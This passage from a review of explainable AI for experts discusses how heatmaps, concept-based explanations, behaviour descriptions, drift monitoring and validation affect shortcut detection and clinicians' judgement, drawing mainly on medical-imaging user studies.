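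Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this on models they had trained to use known shortcuts. One set of models estimated a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray. In the training images, the researchers added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. They then added the same signal to other X-rays and measured how often the model switched its answer to "pre-puberty". They treated a model as faulty if it switched more than 85% of the time and as sound if it switched less than 10%.

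Heatmaps could confirm a visible shortcut that the researchers already knew about. On X-rays with the tag, the faulty model's heatmaps matched the tag's position fairly well, with similarity scores of 0.65 to 0.81 out of 1. But the sound model's heatmaps also highlighted the tag (0.46 to 0.61), much as with the watermarks in *Feature salience*. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

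When the X-rays had no tag, the heatmaps gave no reliable warning. Developers who don't suspect a tag are usually in this position, because they have no reason to choose X-rays that show one. TCAV had a similar limitation. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but when they tested only medical concepts, the faulty and sound models had similar scores. TCAV gave fewer false alarms than the heatmaps, however.

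Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some were told about possible shortcuts and others were not. The table gives the median answer, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"):

| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
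|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without the warning, people who saw an explanation of the faulty model rated it a neutral 3 instead of a 4, so the explanation had some effect but did not lead them to reject the model. The only group that rejected it had been warned about possible shortcuts and had seen TCAV scores. The participants were not specialists in the subject of the images. A radiologist might recognise sooner than they would that a hospital tag has nothing to do with a child's development, but nobody could recognise this from a heatmap of an X-ray that has no tag.

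*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, by contrast, that some explanations may detect unknown shortcuts, and it proposes a way to compare how well different types of explanation do this. Like Adebayo and colleagues, it compares explanations from models with and without a shortcut. A difference would show that the explanations contain some information about the shortcut. But a team assessing one model normally has no copy without the shortcut to compare it with.

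The counterfactual audit of skin-cancer classifiers is more encouraging because dermatologists described patterns that nobody had suggested to them. This suggests a team looking for unsuspected shortcuts should combine methods that change the input with a search for slices, and use heatmaps and TCAV mainly to follow up on a specific suspicion.

### Telling users where the model fails

A developer may know that a model performs poorly on a certain type of case and be unable to fix it soon. New training data can be expensive, and practitioners have reported that fixing one problem made a model fail in unrelated ways. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) therefore tested whether telling users about the weakness helps. The paper's "behavior descriptions" state how a model performs on a certain type of case, without explaining why.

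In an online study, 225 people each did one of three tasks: spotting fake reviews, classifying satellite images or identifying birds. For each task, 25 people worked alone, 25 saw predictions from an AI they were told was 90% accurate, and 25 saw the same predictions with behaviour descriptions. Everyone judged 30 cases, including ten from two categories on which the AI was much less accurate. The descriptions appeared beside those ten.

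The descriptions could make people significantly more accurate, because people corrected more of the AI's mistakes in the weak groups and relied on the AI more in the other cases, where it was usually right. A description added little if people could already see that the AI was wrong, or if they didn't know the right answer themselves. Descriptions had no significant effect on how much people said they trusted the AI or how helpful they found it, although groups of 25 people are too small to rule out a moderate effect.

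These conditions were more favourable than those in a clinic. A third of the cases came from the weak groups, whereas only 8% of the photographs in the skin example are marked. The researchers also knew which cases belonged to each group. In practice, the dermatologist or a second piece of software would have to detect the pen marks before a warning could appear. The descriptions in the study were also true. A team that skipped the check on fresh data might warn users about a weakness that doesn't exist.

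Cabrera and colleagues recommend descriptions that are short, cover common or serious failures, and include advice on what to do. "Accuracy is 65% on marked skin" meets only the first two criteria. Suppose 25 of the 28 errors in the slice are harmless moles that the model classified as melanomas. A more useful warning would be: "This model often mistakes harmless moles for melanomas when there are pen marks on the skin. Take the photograph before marking the lesion." The dermatologist then knows which way the model tends to be wrong and how to avoid the problem.

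Users can also learn about a model's weak points before they start work. Cabrera and colleagues describe an earlier method that teaches people with examples from the regions where a model fails. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) replaces the examples with rules in ordinary language. A rule is easier to remember than a set of examples, and a dermatologist can question it, but people may also apply it to cases it was not meant to cover.

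Suh and colleagues warn that experts may ignore a poorly presented model and keep using a familiar method that works less well. This could happen if developers list the model's weaknesses but omit its strengths or the failures of the method it would replace.

### Stating operating conditions and monitoring them

Engineers are used to machines with limits on speed, load or temperature, and a team can describe a model's limits in the same way. The best of the three bearing networks described earlier detected far fewer faults at 900 revolutions per minute than at 1,500. A maintenance engineer can turn this into an operating condition that allows the model to be used at 1,500 revolutions per minute but rules out relying on a "healthy" result at 900. Speeds in between would need their own tests. If the machine already reports its speed, software can check the condition for every recording and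 mark results that fall outside it.

Such limits can also help with safety assessments. Some people interviewed by Decker and colleagues said that classical safety methods are hard to apply to AI, because safety arguments usually depend on causes, while models learn correlations. Some interviewees favoured certifying models with tests on hidden datasets, while others expected the authorities to demand that developers understand their models in depth. A limit on shaft speed is useful under either approach, because an examiner can test it directly and an engineer can explain why speed affects the vibration.

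Conditions may also change after the model goes into use. In the skin example, 8% of the test photographs had pen marks. If another clinic marks lesions before photographing them, the share there might be 30%. Assuming that accuracy within each group stays the same, overall accuracy would be

$$0.30\times65\%+0.70\times92\%\approx84\%$$

instead of 90%. The team can calculate this without knowing a single diagnosis at the new clinic, where biopsy results may take weeks to arrive. It only has to count the photographs with marks.

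The team also needs to decide how large a change should prompt action. In a week with 200 photographs, a clinic like the original one would send about 16 marked ones, with a standard deviation of about 3.8. A count of 28 is more than three standard deviations above that, so someone should find out what has changed. A dermatologist can work out what to look for from an alert that reads "28 marked photographs this week, 16 expected", but not from one that reads "the distribution of embeddings has shifted".

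Counting known properties can't reveal a new one. For example, a camera with unusual colours might reduce accuracy while the share of marked photographs stays at 8%. So the team still has to compare a sample of the model's outputs with confirmed diagnoses and search the new errors for further slices.

### Correcting the model with the expert's objections

A warning leaves the model unchanged, and an intervention in a concept bottleneck model corrects only one case. To change the model's behaviour for everyone, developers can use the expert's objections in training. In a 2017 paper that Adebayo and colleagues cite, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez proposed to train models by constraining their explanations. In a simple version, the expert marks the parts of each image that should not matter, such as a ruler, and training minimises

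$$\sum_i\Bigl[L_Y\bigl(f(x_i),y_i\bigr)+\lambda\sum_j m_{ij}\Bigl(\frac{\partial s(x_i)}{\partial x_{ij}}\Bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

The first term penalises wrong outputs. In the second, s is the model's score for melanoma, and the derivative measures how quickly that score changes with pixel j of image i. Because m is 1 if the expert marked that pixel and 0 otherwise, the second term penalises sensitivity to marked pixels only. The developer needs to set λ high enough to remove the shortcut, but setting it too high may make the model less accurate.

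A shortcut can survive this treatment. Suppose a model calculates its score as 1 × lesion + 3 × ruler + 0 × ink, where each input is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. The expert marks the ruler, so the penalty is λ × 3² = 9λ. Suppose also that rulers and ink always appear together in the training photographs. Training can then change the formula to 1 × lesion + 0 × ruler + 3 × ink. Every training photograph gets the same score as before, and the penalty falls to 0. The heatmaps no longer highlight the ruler, so the expert may believe that the problem is gone.

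Real models have behaved similarly. The melanoma classifier that Dreyer and colleagues audited stayed sensitive to artefacts even without the neurons for them. Ghosh and colleagues cite a study that compares the problem to Whac-A-Mole, because suppressing one shortcut can strengthen another. The penalty also can't remove a shortcut that has no specific location, such as the blurred background in Adebayo and colleagues' experiment, unless the expert marks the whole background.

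Ghosh and colleagues' software, LADDER, doesn't depend on heatmaps. For each property it identifies, it estimates which images have that property and builds a balanced training set. It then retrains only the classifier's final layer, producing one corrected version for each property. For a new image, it uses the version whose property the image matches best. The design leaves clinicians to confirm the suspected properties before the correction.

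On patients with a collapsed lung but no chest tube, this raised accuracy from 60.3% to 76.2%. The best of five other correction methods reached 71.3%. The starting figure of 60.3% is higher than the 31% reported earlier, probably because the 31% came from a group that the software had selected. For cancers without calcifications, small calcium deposits that the mammogram model had used as a shortcut, accuracy rose from 69.8% to 76.4%.

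These gains are substantial, but the corrected model still gets about a quarter of the untreated patients wrong. After any correction, the team should retest the model on new cases from the original slice and from any slices the shortcut could have moved to. For the invented melanoma model, that means testing it on photographs with ink but no ruler. The training collection contains none, so the dermatologist may have to take them.

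## What explanations in expert terms do to expert judgement

A dermatologist who reads that a classifier found grey patterns in a lesion may understand the classifier better, trust it more, diagnose more accurately, or notice more often when it is wrong. One of these can happen without the others. A convincing explanation can raise trust in a wrong diagnosis, and a doctor can understand an explanation without diagnosing any better. Researchers therefore need to measure each effect separately, but most experiments with experts measure only some of them.

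### Melanoma diagnosis with the dermatologist's own criteria

Chanda and colleagues built a bottleneck model around the melanoma criteria listed earlier, such as thick branched lines and grey patterns. Fourteen dermatologists, who knew the correct diagnoses, annotated 3,611 images of melanomas and moles. For each image, they chose the criteria that explained the diagnosis and outlined where they saw them. The model learned to predict these criteria, and it diagnoses melanoma when it finds at least two that indicate melanoma. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on melanomas and its accuracy on moles, was 81%, compared with 80% for an ordinary network.

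The system shows the criteria in words and outlines the matching areas of the lesion. Dermatologists who advised on the design had objected that a coloured heatmap hid the lesion.

The classifier's chosen criteria overlapped with a clinician's about as little as two clinicians' criteria overlapped with each other. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap was 0.27 between classifier and clinician and 0.28 between pairs of clinicians.

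In the experiment, 116 clinicians diagnosed about 15 images each. They worked first without AI, then with the classifier's diagnosis, and finally with its diagnosis and explanation:

| Measure | No AI | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the classifier | not applicable | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the classifier was wrong | not applicable | 63.0% | 67.9% |
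| Average confidence in own diagnosis | not shown | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Average trust in the classifier (1 to 10) | not applicable | 6.7 | 7.0 |

Nearly all the improvement in accuracy came from the model's diagnosis. With the explanation added, 52 clinicians improved and 34 got worse. The average gain of about one percentage point was not statistically significant.

Confidence and trust did rise significantly. Chanda and colleagues put the increases at 12% and 18%, but the average ratings rose by only about a quarter of a point. The percentages are probably averages of the percentage change for each image. That way, a rise from 2 to 4 counts as +100%, while a fall from 4 to 2 counts as only −50%.

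When clinicians and the classifier both diagnosed a melanoma, clinicians trusted the classifier somewhat more if its explanation gave the criteria they had chosen themselves (a correlation of 0.23). In the last phase, the display also showed the classifier's certainty, but this made no difference to trust, which averaged 6.95 when certainty was high and 6.96 when it was low. The clinicians responded to how plausible the explanation was and ignored a direct warning that the diagnosis might be wrong.

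The explanations may also have made clinicians more likely to accept errors. Agreement with wrong diagnoses rose by about five points (95% interval −1.2 to +10.9). The experiment therefore doesn't rule out a considerable increase in over-reliance, and it provides no evidence that explanations in familiar terms protect against it.

Clinicians who used dermatoscopy regularly and took part in scientific discussions about it gained more from the explanations than from the diagnosis alone. Those who rarely used it became less accurate when they saw the explanations. The correlation with experience was weak (0.2), but its direction makes sense, because an explanation such as "pseudopods at the lesion margin" helps only readers who can recognise pseudopods.

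### Tracking where dermatologists look

A follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), did find a gain in accuracy. It recorded the eye movements of 76 dermatologists as they each diagnosed 16 images, half of them melanomas. They diagnosed the images first with only the classifier's diagnosis, then again with explanations as well. Their balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. This increase of 2.8 percentage points was statistically significant, but it amounts to less than half an image per dermatologist. Accuracy rose for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

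The researchers suggest several reasons why this study found an effect and the earlier one did not. The dermatologists only had to give a diagnosis, without rating their confidence and trust each time. The classifier was more accurate, and it displayed only the explanation it was most confident about.

The gain may have other causes. Everyone saw the explanations second, so some of it may come from looking at the images twice. The researchers cite evidence that doctors rarely recognise medical images they have seen before, but the dermatologists could still have become more familiar with the task and the classifier. They also agreed with the classifier slightly more often in the second phase, in 87.4% of the cases with eye-tracking data, up from 85.5%. The classifier had a balanced accuracy of 86.5% on the collection the images came from, higher than the dermatologists' own, so following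 it more often would have made them more accurate.

The new classifier's explanations are also less directly connected to its diagnoses. In the 2024 version, the criteria determined the diagnosis, whereas the 2025 version predicts the diagnosis and the criteria as separate outputs. This let the developers train it on images that no dermatologist had annotated. But a dermatologist who confirms that the grey patterns are present has checked only that the explanation describes the image correctly, not necessarily that the patterns are the reason for the diagnosis.

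The eye tracker counted fixations, which are moments of about 0.3 seconds when the gaze rests on one spot. With explanations, dermatologists made 22.7 fixations per image when they disagreed with the classifier and 16.7 when they agreed. The difference was similar without explanations (19.6 and 14.2). Dermatologists evidently look more closely when the classifier contradicts them. That helps if their first impression is right, but they may look less closely when they and the classifier make the same mistake.

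### Phishing emails and sparrows

In both melanoma studies, every participant received each kind of help in the same order. Bogani and colleagues randomly assigned each person to only one kind of help. In their first experiment, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the second, 342 people decided which of two sparrow species a photograph showed.

One group in each experiment had no AI. A second group saw a concept bottleneck model's prediction, a third also saw which of six concepts the model had detected, and a fourth could change those concepts and watch the prediction update. The email concepts included "time pressure" and "reply request", and the sparrow concepts included "striped chest". Everyone judged ten items, and the model was right about eight of them.

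| Task | No AI | Prediction only | Prediction and concepts | Concepts that people could change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Sparrows | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |

People who saw the concepts were slightly more accurate than the model alone (80%) and clearly more accurate than people without AI. But in both experiments, their overall accuracy was not significantly higher than that of people who saw only the prediction. For sparrows, only the two groups with concepts were significantly more accurate than the group without AI. This is weaker evidence for the concepts than it seems, because the group that saw only predictions scored between the concept groups and the group without AI, and did not differ significantly from either.

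When the model misjudged an email, 68% of people who saw fixed concepts still gave the right answer, compared with 55% of those who saw only the prediction. Most people have read many emails, so they could tell that a supposedly urgent message wasn't urgent.

The sparrow task showed no such protection. The published averages imply that, on photographs the model got wrong, people were right roughly 69% of the time without AI, about 55% with the prediction alone and 50% with fixed concepts. People who could change the concepts were right 60% of the time. These differences were not statistically significant, and rounding could put each of the first three figures off by several points. Still, the results give no reason to think that displaying concepts helps people catch errors in an unfamiliar task.

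About a third of the people who could change the concepts never did so (36% for emails and 35% for sparrows). People were more likely to change a concept when the model had got it wrong. For sparrows, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones. For emails, where the concepts are more a matter of opinion, they changed 22% of the wrong concepts and 9% of the right ones.

Changing a concept was associated with more accurate answers only for sparrows. People were right about 88% of the photographs for which they changed at least one concept, and 79% of the others. Excluding people who never changed anything, the group's accuracy was 86%, significantly higher than that of the group shown only the prediction. But this compares the more active members of one group with everyone in another. Bogani and colleagues argue that motivation is unlikely to explain the whole result, because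 the same exclusion made no difference for emails. Motivation could still explain part of it, since extra effort may help more when the answer is visible in the picture.

The controls also made people a little more sceptical. Those who used them rated the model lower on whether it could do better than a human novice, though overall trust didn't differ significantly between the groups. This scepticism may be an improvement, since the model is wrong one time in five.

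The participants were lay people recruited online, not ornithologists or security specialists. Bogani and colleagues also chose sparrow photographs in which all six features were visible and checked the labels by hand, a standard that few collections of medical images meet.

### Dermatology experts who could correct the model

The closest test with specialists is much smaller. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) asked 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology to diagnose ten images. Each image showed either a melanoma or a seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth that can look like a melanoma. A bottleneck model gave its diagnosis and values for 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and the experts could adjust each value with a slider. The model diagnosed seven of the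 ten images correctly.

Seven of the 12 experts used the sliders, making 93 changes. Only 14 of these changed the model's diagnosis. The experts' corrections mostly brought the concept values closer to the dataset's labels, but the model's diagnoses didn't become more accurate. In the knee experiments described earlier, by contrast, a program that corrected the concepts reduced the error considerably. Furby and colleagues conclude that their model gave weight to different concepts from those the experts thought worth correcting.

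Experts who used the sliders diagnosed 78.6% of the images correctly, compared with 78.0% for those who didn't. Half of the experts also had heatmaps and were more accurate than the other half (81.7% against 75.0%), but with six people in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Furby and colleagues suggest that the sliders helped experts trust the model to the right degree. On images where experts changed a concept, they agreed with the model's original diagnosis 65.6% of the time, close to its accuracy of 70%. On the other images, they agreed 81.8% of the time. However, experts chose when to use the sliders, and may have done so when they already disagreed with the model. An agreement rate close to the model's accuracy also doesn't show that experts trusted it appropriately, because they could have rejected correct diagnoses and accepted wrong ones.

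Bogani and colleagues point out that the study had no group without AI, no group with only the diagnosis, and no group that could see the concepts but not change them. It therefore can't show whether the concepts, the sliders or the AI as a whole made the experts better or worse.

Furby and colleagues did include some of these comparisons in a second study, in which 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from a model. Players who saw the concepts, such as the total value of their cards, made significantly more accurate moves than players who saw only the advice. Letting players change the concepts did not significantly improve accuracy further.

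### The wider evidence from medical imaging

The review of 51 medical-imaging studies by Ud Din and colleagues puts these experiments in context. The studies involved 861 clinicians in total, but the median study had only ten. Six studies tested concept-based explanations, including the fetal ultrasound and prostate MRI systems described earlier. The reviewers also recorded what each study measured with a dedicated test or questionnaire, and whether the explanations helped:

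| Outcome | Studies that measured it | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnosis and other decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety when the AI is wrong | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The results for understanding are weaker than they look, because many studies relied on clinicians' own judgements of how clear an explanation was. One study tested what 27 ophthalmologists had understood from six kinds of explanation and found that they often overestimated their comprehension.

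The results for decisions also need care, since they can include the benefit of the AI itself. In a study by Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons in grading brain tumours rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the AI's prediction alone, and to 88.5% when a heatmap was added. Ud Din and colleagues count the study as positive because of the total rise, but the heatmap's contribution was not significant. It was less than one percentage point, as was the explanation's contribution with the melanoma classifier in 2024. Of the decisions that the neurosurgeons changed because of the heatmap, 31% changed to a wrong answer.

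Laboratory results may not hold in a busy hospital. In a study by Carlile, Hurt and colleagues, 45 emergency physicians received predictions and heatmaps for chest X-rays while treating patients during the Covid-19 pandemic. They did not change their diagnoses, even though the model was accurate.

How clinicians use an explanation may depend on their seniority. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) describes screen recordings of 12 clinicians in nephrology and obstetrics. The nine senior clinicians probed the data to test the model's logic, while the three junior clinicians tended to build their analysis around its ready-made summary. The paper also reports a test with eight clinicians in which accuracy was 10% higher with the system, but the test was too small to distinguish this gain from chance.

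### When clinicians follow wrong advice

Over-reliance, or automation bias, means accepting a system's output when one's own judgement or the available evidence should have led one to reject it. To measure it, researchers must include cases that the AI gets wrong and report them separately. Only six of the 51 imaging studies explicitly did something like this.

Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations of a breast-cancer model. The extra detail made the explanations harder to understand and the clinicians less accurate than with the simplest version, but it didn't change how much they trusted the model. Gallée, Lisson and colleagues showed six clinicians scores for named attributes together with typical example images. The clinicians' confidence rose for wrong predictions as well as correct ones.

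The second study is evidence that concept-based explanations can also cause over-reliance, because its explanations were scores for named attributes, which are in the expert's terms. Ud Din and colleagues instead discuss it under heatmaps and other attributions, which they consider ineffective against over-reliance, and describe concept-based methods as promising.

In a third study, *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) asked ten Italian clinicians whether they agreed with a model's predictions about which Covid-19 patients needed a hospital bed. Each clinician judged ten patients, including five chosen because the model was wrong about them. The clinicians agreed with 86% of all the predictions. Ud Din and colleagues mistakenly report this as the rate for the wrong predictions alone.

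The true rate of agreement with wrong predictions must still have been high. The ten clinicians made 100 judgements, half on correct predictions and half on wrong ones, and agreed with the prediction 86 times. At most 50 of those agreements could have been with correct predictions, so the clinicians accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones, or 72%, even though they knew that some predictions would be wrong.

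This doesn't prove that the explanations misled the clinicians. Every patient's record came with three explanations, so the study can't compare decisions made with and without them, and the researchers didn't ask for the clinicians' own decisions beforehand. "Wrong" here means that the model disagreed with what the hospital had done during the pandemic, and the two clinicians who commented aloud suggested that many of these patients were borderline cases. Agreement tended to be higher among more experienced clinicians and lower among the three who were familiar with AI.

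Other studies found similar results. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians and found that half trusted false diagnoses across the explanation methods tested, although 88% considered it important for AI to explain its diagnoses. In an experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Heatmaps, with or without numerical attributes, did not make them less likely to follow incorrect suggestions. The researchers had designed these explanations by hand, so a poor explanation algorithm did not cause this result.

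The largest of these studies had 457 clinicians diagnose acute respiratory failure. According to *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), their accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when they saw a deliberately biased model's predictions with explanations, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. The biased predictions may have caused the whole drop, so the result shows only that the explanations failed to prevent harm.

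Explanations can persuade clinicians, but clinicians can also overlook them. In an eye-tracking study by Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, physicians paid no more attention to the explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe. The dermatologists in the melanoma study looked longer at images on which they disagreed with the classifier. An explanation can't alert doctors to an error if they study it only after they suspect one.

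The two studies with positive safety results both had clinicians compare alternatives. In one, ten clinicians saw evidence for and against a diagnosis side by side. In the other, 16 clinicians saw similar past cases, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. Both studies, by Cabitza and colleagues, were small, but they suggest a way to present concepts. A display could list the features that support a melanoma diagnosis next to those that support a mole, instead of only the features that support the model's answer. Written reasons from a language model would also need to cover both alternatives, since such reasons made the public more likely to accept a classifier's mistakes.

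### The case for validation instead

Some critics doubt that doctors should receive explanations for individual patients. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that current methods are unlikely to earn health workers' trust or make an AI's decisions transparent at the level of individual patients, although these benefits are commonly claimed for explanations. They consider thorough validation a better way to establish whether a model is reliable. Internal validation tests a model on new cases from the source of its training data, and external validation tests it on cases from elsewhere.

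*To explain or not to explain?*, an article on clinical decision support, notes that health professionals often prefer information from a source they know to be reliable over a full understanding of how it was produced. An explanation may make a wrong prediction harder to recognise, and doctors may mistake a correlation for a cause. Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* reports that Babic and colleagues also warn of "ersatz understanding" among physicians, in which an explanation added after the fact gives them a false impression that they understand the model better.

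The melanoma classifier from the eye-tracking study shows why validation is needed. Its balanced accuracy was 86.5% on new images from the clinics that had supplied its training data, but 76.9% on images from another clinic. A dermatologist at that clinic could not have learned this from the explanations, because they would have used the same familiar terms and given no sign that the diagnoses were less reliable there.

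In their 2024 paper, Chanda and colleagues agree with Ghassemi and colleagues that thorough validation matters, but argue that clinicians also need to see the reasons for a diagnosis, both to have justified trust in a reliable system and to diagnose better with its help. Their own experiment supports this only in part, because trust rose but accuracy did not rise significantly, and trust didn't fall when the classifier was uncertain.

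Critics also object that any explanation simplifies a model with millions of parameters. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, which sets out arguments and rebuttals side by side, includes a reply that compares such explanations with the ideal gas law. The law leaves out almost everything about individual molecules, yet it helps people understand how gases behave. The comparison is fair but incomplete. Physicists know under which conditions the gas law fails because they have tested it against real gases. An explanation of a model deserves the same confidence only after similar tests, which many explanations have never had. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) also defend explanations against the critics in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*.

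Validation has weaknesses of its own. A doctor can't tell from an overall accuracy of 77% whether the model is wrong about a particular patient. External validation can also miss a shortcut that exists everywhere. For example, a model that relies on rulers will pass the test in every clinic that uses them in the same way. Testing a model alone also doesn't measure how accurate people are when they use it. The 457 clinicians would have done better without any AI than with the biased model, and only a test that included them could have measured the difference.

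The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, an account of a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using explanations to audit and monitor AI systems and find their flaws. The counterfactual audit of skin-cancer classifiers used explanations this way. Slices serve the same purpose, as a form of validation in the expert's terms. The two sides disagree mainly about showing an explanation to a doctor during a diagnosis. On this question, the evidence so far better supports the critics, since the gains in accuracy have been small or absent and few studies show that explanations protect against errors.

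### Predicting failures and agreeing about them

The experiments provide little evidence about shared understanding between developers and experts. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, analysed 82 user studies and note that most work in the field concentrates on understanding, trust and performance. None of the reader studies and interaction experiments described in this section had experts predict which future cases the model would get wrong, or compared their predictions with a developer's. Ud Din and colleagues did not track either outcome.

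Accuracy on the model's mistakes comes closest, but it doesn't show whether experts know where the model tends to fail. A dermatologist who recognises a harmless mole can reject a wrong diagnosis without knowing that the classifier struggles with photographs from a particular camera. The experiment on descriptions of a model's weak points didn't test whether people could identify those weak points either, because participants were given them.

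Ud Din and colleagues also found no study that followed clinicians long enough to show whether they learn when to rely on a model, whether they stop reading its explanations, or whether they lose some of their own skill. They found no measurements of what happened to patients either.

A team could measure prediction and agreement with very little equipment. Suppose a classifier will misdiagnose eight of 40 new photographs. Before seeing its output, a dermatologist and a developer separately mark the ten they expect it to get wrong. Someone guessing at random would find two of the errors on average. If each finds five, both know something about the classifier's weaknesses.

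The dermatologist and the developer may know different things. If only two of the errors appear on both lists, they have found all eight between them, but for different reasons. The dermatologist may have marked lesions with an unusual pattern, and the developer may have marked photographs with poor lighting. They could then compare their reasons, study an explanation together and repeat the exercise with 40 new photographs. If the explanation works, each should find more of the errors, including some of the kind that only the other found the first time.
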